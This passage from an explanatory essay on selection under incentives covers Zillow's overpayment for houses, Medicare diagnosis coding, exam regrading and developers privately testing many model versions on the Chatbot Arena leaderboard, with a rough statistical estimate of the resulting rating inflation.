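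The choice of markets is only indirect evidence that sellers exploit errors. A company would prefer houses whose value is easy to predict even if owners had no private information, because such houses tie up less money and involve less risk. The 5 per cent figure comes from a model fitted to the data, not from an observed market collapse at that point.

Zillow, a property website known for its automated valuations, stopped buying houses in November 2021. Its results for the previous quarter included a write-down of about $304 million on houses it had overpaid for. The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed unpredictable house prices and the volatility they caused in the company's earnings. Stanford GSB reports that Amit Seru, who co-wrote the paper, was not surprised, since the paper had described the pitfalls of this business the year before.

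Other causes probably contributed. House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic and then slowed, so forecasts could be too high for every house at once. Zillow was also short of workers to renovate its houses. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, reported that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's to buy more houses. Opendoor, a rival, stayed in business even though its sellers had the same advantage over its pricing algorithm.

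The records of refused offers could help separate these explanations. If price growth had simply slowed, the houses whose owners refused would have sold for less than the valuation by about as much as the houses Zillow bought. If owners exploited what they knew, the houses whose owners refused would have sold for more, relative to the valuation, than the ones Zillow bought.

### AI developers who test many versions

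Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them. A high ranking brings a developer publicity and can help attract customers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers had tested several private versions of a model on the site before releasing one. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. Developers could withhold the results of versions that did badly, so the public saw only the ratings that developers chose to reveal.

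The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model to the site, and the copies' ratings differed by 17 points. The ratings of two different versions of a larger model differed by 38. In a separate experiment, training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely available parameters received about 30 per cent between them.

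LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of the paper's figures and its conclusion. It replied that any developer could submit versions for testing, that choosing the version people like best is a reasonable use of the site, and that new votes after release correct a rating that was high by luck.

A rough calculation supports the last point. A rating based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 27 equally good versions would be overrated by about 13 points. If the chosen version collected another 30,000 votes after release, the overestimate would fall to about 1 point.

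However, the versions may differ in ways that please voters without making the answers more useful. Suppose the 27 versions have the same true quality but differ in their appeal to voters, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The winner's rating will be about 42 points too high, and about 38 of those points will remain no matter how many people vote, because new voters like the same things as old ones. A company that wants correct answers would call this an error, but one that wants a chatbot people enjoy would call the rating accurate.

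The new votes also have to be for the model that people can get. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, adjusted for conversation, reached second place on LMArena. The version that Meta released to the public was tested later and ranked about 30 places lower. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy had not matched its expectations, and changed the policy. The drop doesn't isolate the effect of testing many versions, because Meta had designed the two models differently.

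### When an incentive makes selection matter

In all these cases, payment depends on the score, and the selector either can easily try many cases or has information that the scoring system lacks. The same error keeps occurring, and the true value becomes known late or never. These cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so one would expect to find such conditions in hindsight. Cases that lack one of these conditions are a better test of whether it matters.

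Most doctors in traditional Medicare are not paid according to the diagnosis, yet their high-risk stroke diagnoses were almost always wrong. Errors can therefore be common within some group of cases without an adverse incentive. Geruso and Layton's comparison does show an effect of the incentive, since the same people receive higher scores once an insurer profits from them. An auditor who wants to know whether an incentive matters needs a comparison of this kind, because ordinary carelessness can also produce a high error rate.

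Sellers have little private knowledge when the goods are standardised. Buchak and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why dealers have historically handled a larger share of car sales than of house sales, since cars are more alike and easier to price. Cars are also easier to move to another market, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. New York's exams better isolate the effect of being able to try again. Schools still wanted their pupils to pass after the reform, but teachers could no longer regrade papers from their own school, and the bunching disappeared.

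An error that does not repeat does limited damage. New votes remove the luck in a leaderboard rating, but not the effect of voters' taste for a certain style. Confusing past strokes with current ones is also a repeated error, and it can earn an insurer money every year until somebody corrects the record.

House buying is the exception to late settlement. A company that buys a house to resell learns within months what it is worth, and bears any loss itself. Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses but stopped buying them within a few years, while Medicare was still waiting in November 2026 for audit results on payments from 2018. A company can still lose a lot if it buys many houses before it has resold the first ones. If it buys 3,000 a month and needs four months to resell each one, it will own about 12,000 before the first sales show that its valuations were too high. It could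 limit the damage by buying and reselling a few hundred houses first, then expanding only if the prices held up.
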